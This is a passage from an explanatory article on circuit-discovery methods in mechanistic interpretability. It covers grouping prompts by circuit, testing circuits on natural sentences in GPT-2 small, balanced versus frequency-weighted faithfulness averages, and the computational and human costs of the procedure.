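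The method did best on the seven pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit had transferred to the other. On the other pairs, it was not consistently better than random grouping. In the seven pairs, it put all the indirect object prompts, and 87 to 99% of the entity-binding prompts, into groups dominated by one variant. Different circuits explained different variants clearly in four of the seven pairs and less clearly in a fifth. Random grouping produced a visible boundary in two of the seven.

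In these single-task tests, Rai and colleagues had to specify the number of groups. When the method set the number automatically, it split the prompts too finely, producing a median of 10 groups where there were only two or three variants. This seriously limits its use for discovering how many mechanisms there are. Rai and colleagues present the groups as hypotheses to test, and leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group or interpret a group with no obvious common feature.

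The grouping also depends on which edges score highly on single prompts, where estimation error is large. Two prompts may have interchangeable circuits even if their high-scoring edges differ, and the model may send different signals along the same edges on different prompts. A clean split between names and letters therefore doesn't prove that the model uses two mechanisms, especially as the letter prompts contain the extra word "Person".

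The balanced design makes the groups easier to interpret. A researcher could group the 1,280 prompts and count how often each level of the seven factors appears in each group. If one group contained 95% BABA prompts but about equal numbers of "and" and "alongside" prompts, name order would probably be the dividing factor. In an ordinary prompt set, several features may change together, so the same group could have many explanations. The researcher would next test each group's circuit on the other groups, using held-out templates.

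### Try ordinary sentences

The last test uses naturally occurring sentences. Researchers could search a large collection of web text for sentences in which one named person gives something to another, cut each sentence just before the recipient's name, and compare the model's logits for the two names. They could then ablate the circuit and, for comparison, random sets of the same number of components. If the circuit matters for the task in general, ablating it should reduce the preference for the right name much more than ablating the random sets does.

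Finding reference prompts is harder. CircuitKIT can create some by detecting a name and replacing it with another, but many replacements will have a different number of tokens from the original. CircuitKIT also includes two search methods that need only the original text. *IBCircuit* learns which components to keep by balancing the model's performance against the size of the circuit. *CD-T* splits each activation into a part relevant to a chosen source and a part that isn't, and follows both through the model. Both methods make it possible to search for a circuit in sentences that have no natural reference prompt, but neither removes confounds.

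Labeling the natural sentences by the same seven factors would show which cells are common in practice. A balanced design gives rare and common kinds of sentence equal weight, which helps to find failures but gives a misleading estimate of everyday performance. It is therefore worth reporting both the balanced average and an average weighted by how often each kind occurs in natural text. If a circuit had a faithfulness of 0.9 with "and" and 0.4 with "alongside", its balanced average would be 0.65. If 95% of natural sentences used "and" and the rest used "alongside", its weighted average would be about 0.88.

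Ordinary sentences also vary in several ways at once, which templates were meant to prevent. Longer sentences, for example, may also contain rarer names, more people and more pronouns. If the circuit does badly on them, the researcher won't know which difference is responsible and will have to return to controlled prompts to find out.

### What the procedure costs

The computation is manageable with estimated edge scores. For 1,280 prompts and GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, about 42 million scores take up roughly 170 megabytes. Once a researcher has saved them, finding 100 circuits from resampled prompts only requires new averages. Measuring every effect exactly would take about 42 million patched runs for a single search. Rai and colleagues used direct ablation only with GPT-2 small, and with 200 prompts per circuit instead of 600. In models with a million edges, most researchers could not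 measure every effect exactly for this design.

Token alignment takes more human effort. Each template has to keep the important words in matching positions across both name orders, several connecting words and optional extra sentences. Labeled spans can handle names of different lengths, but someone has to define and check the spans. Requiring every word to be one token is easier but excludes many of the rare names that the design is supposed to test.

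No prompt set can cover every possible template. If a circuit works on 59 randomly chosen templates, a researcher can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 5% of similar templates. The circuit could still fail every time on a new kind of sentence.
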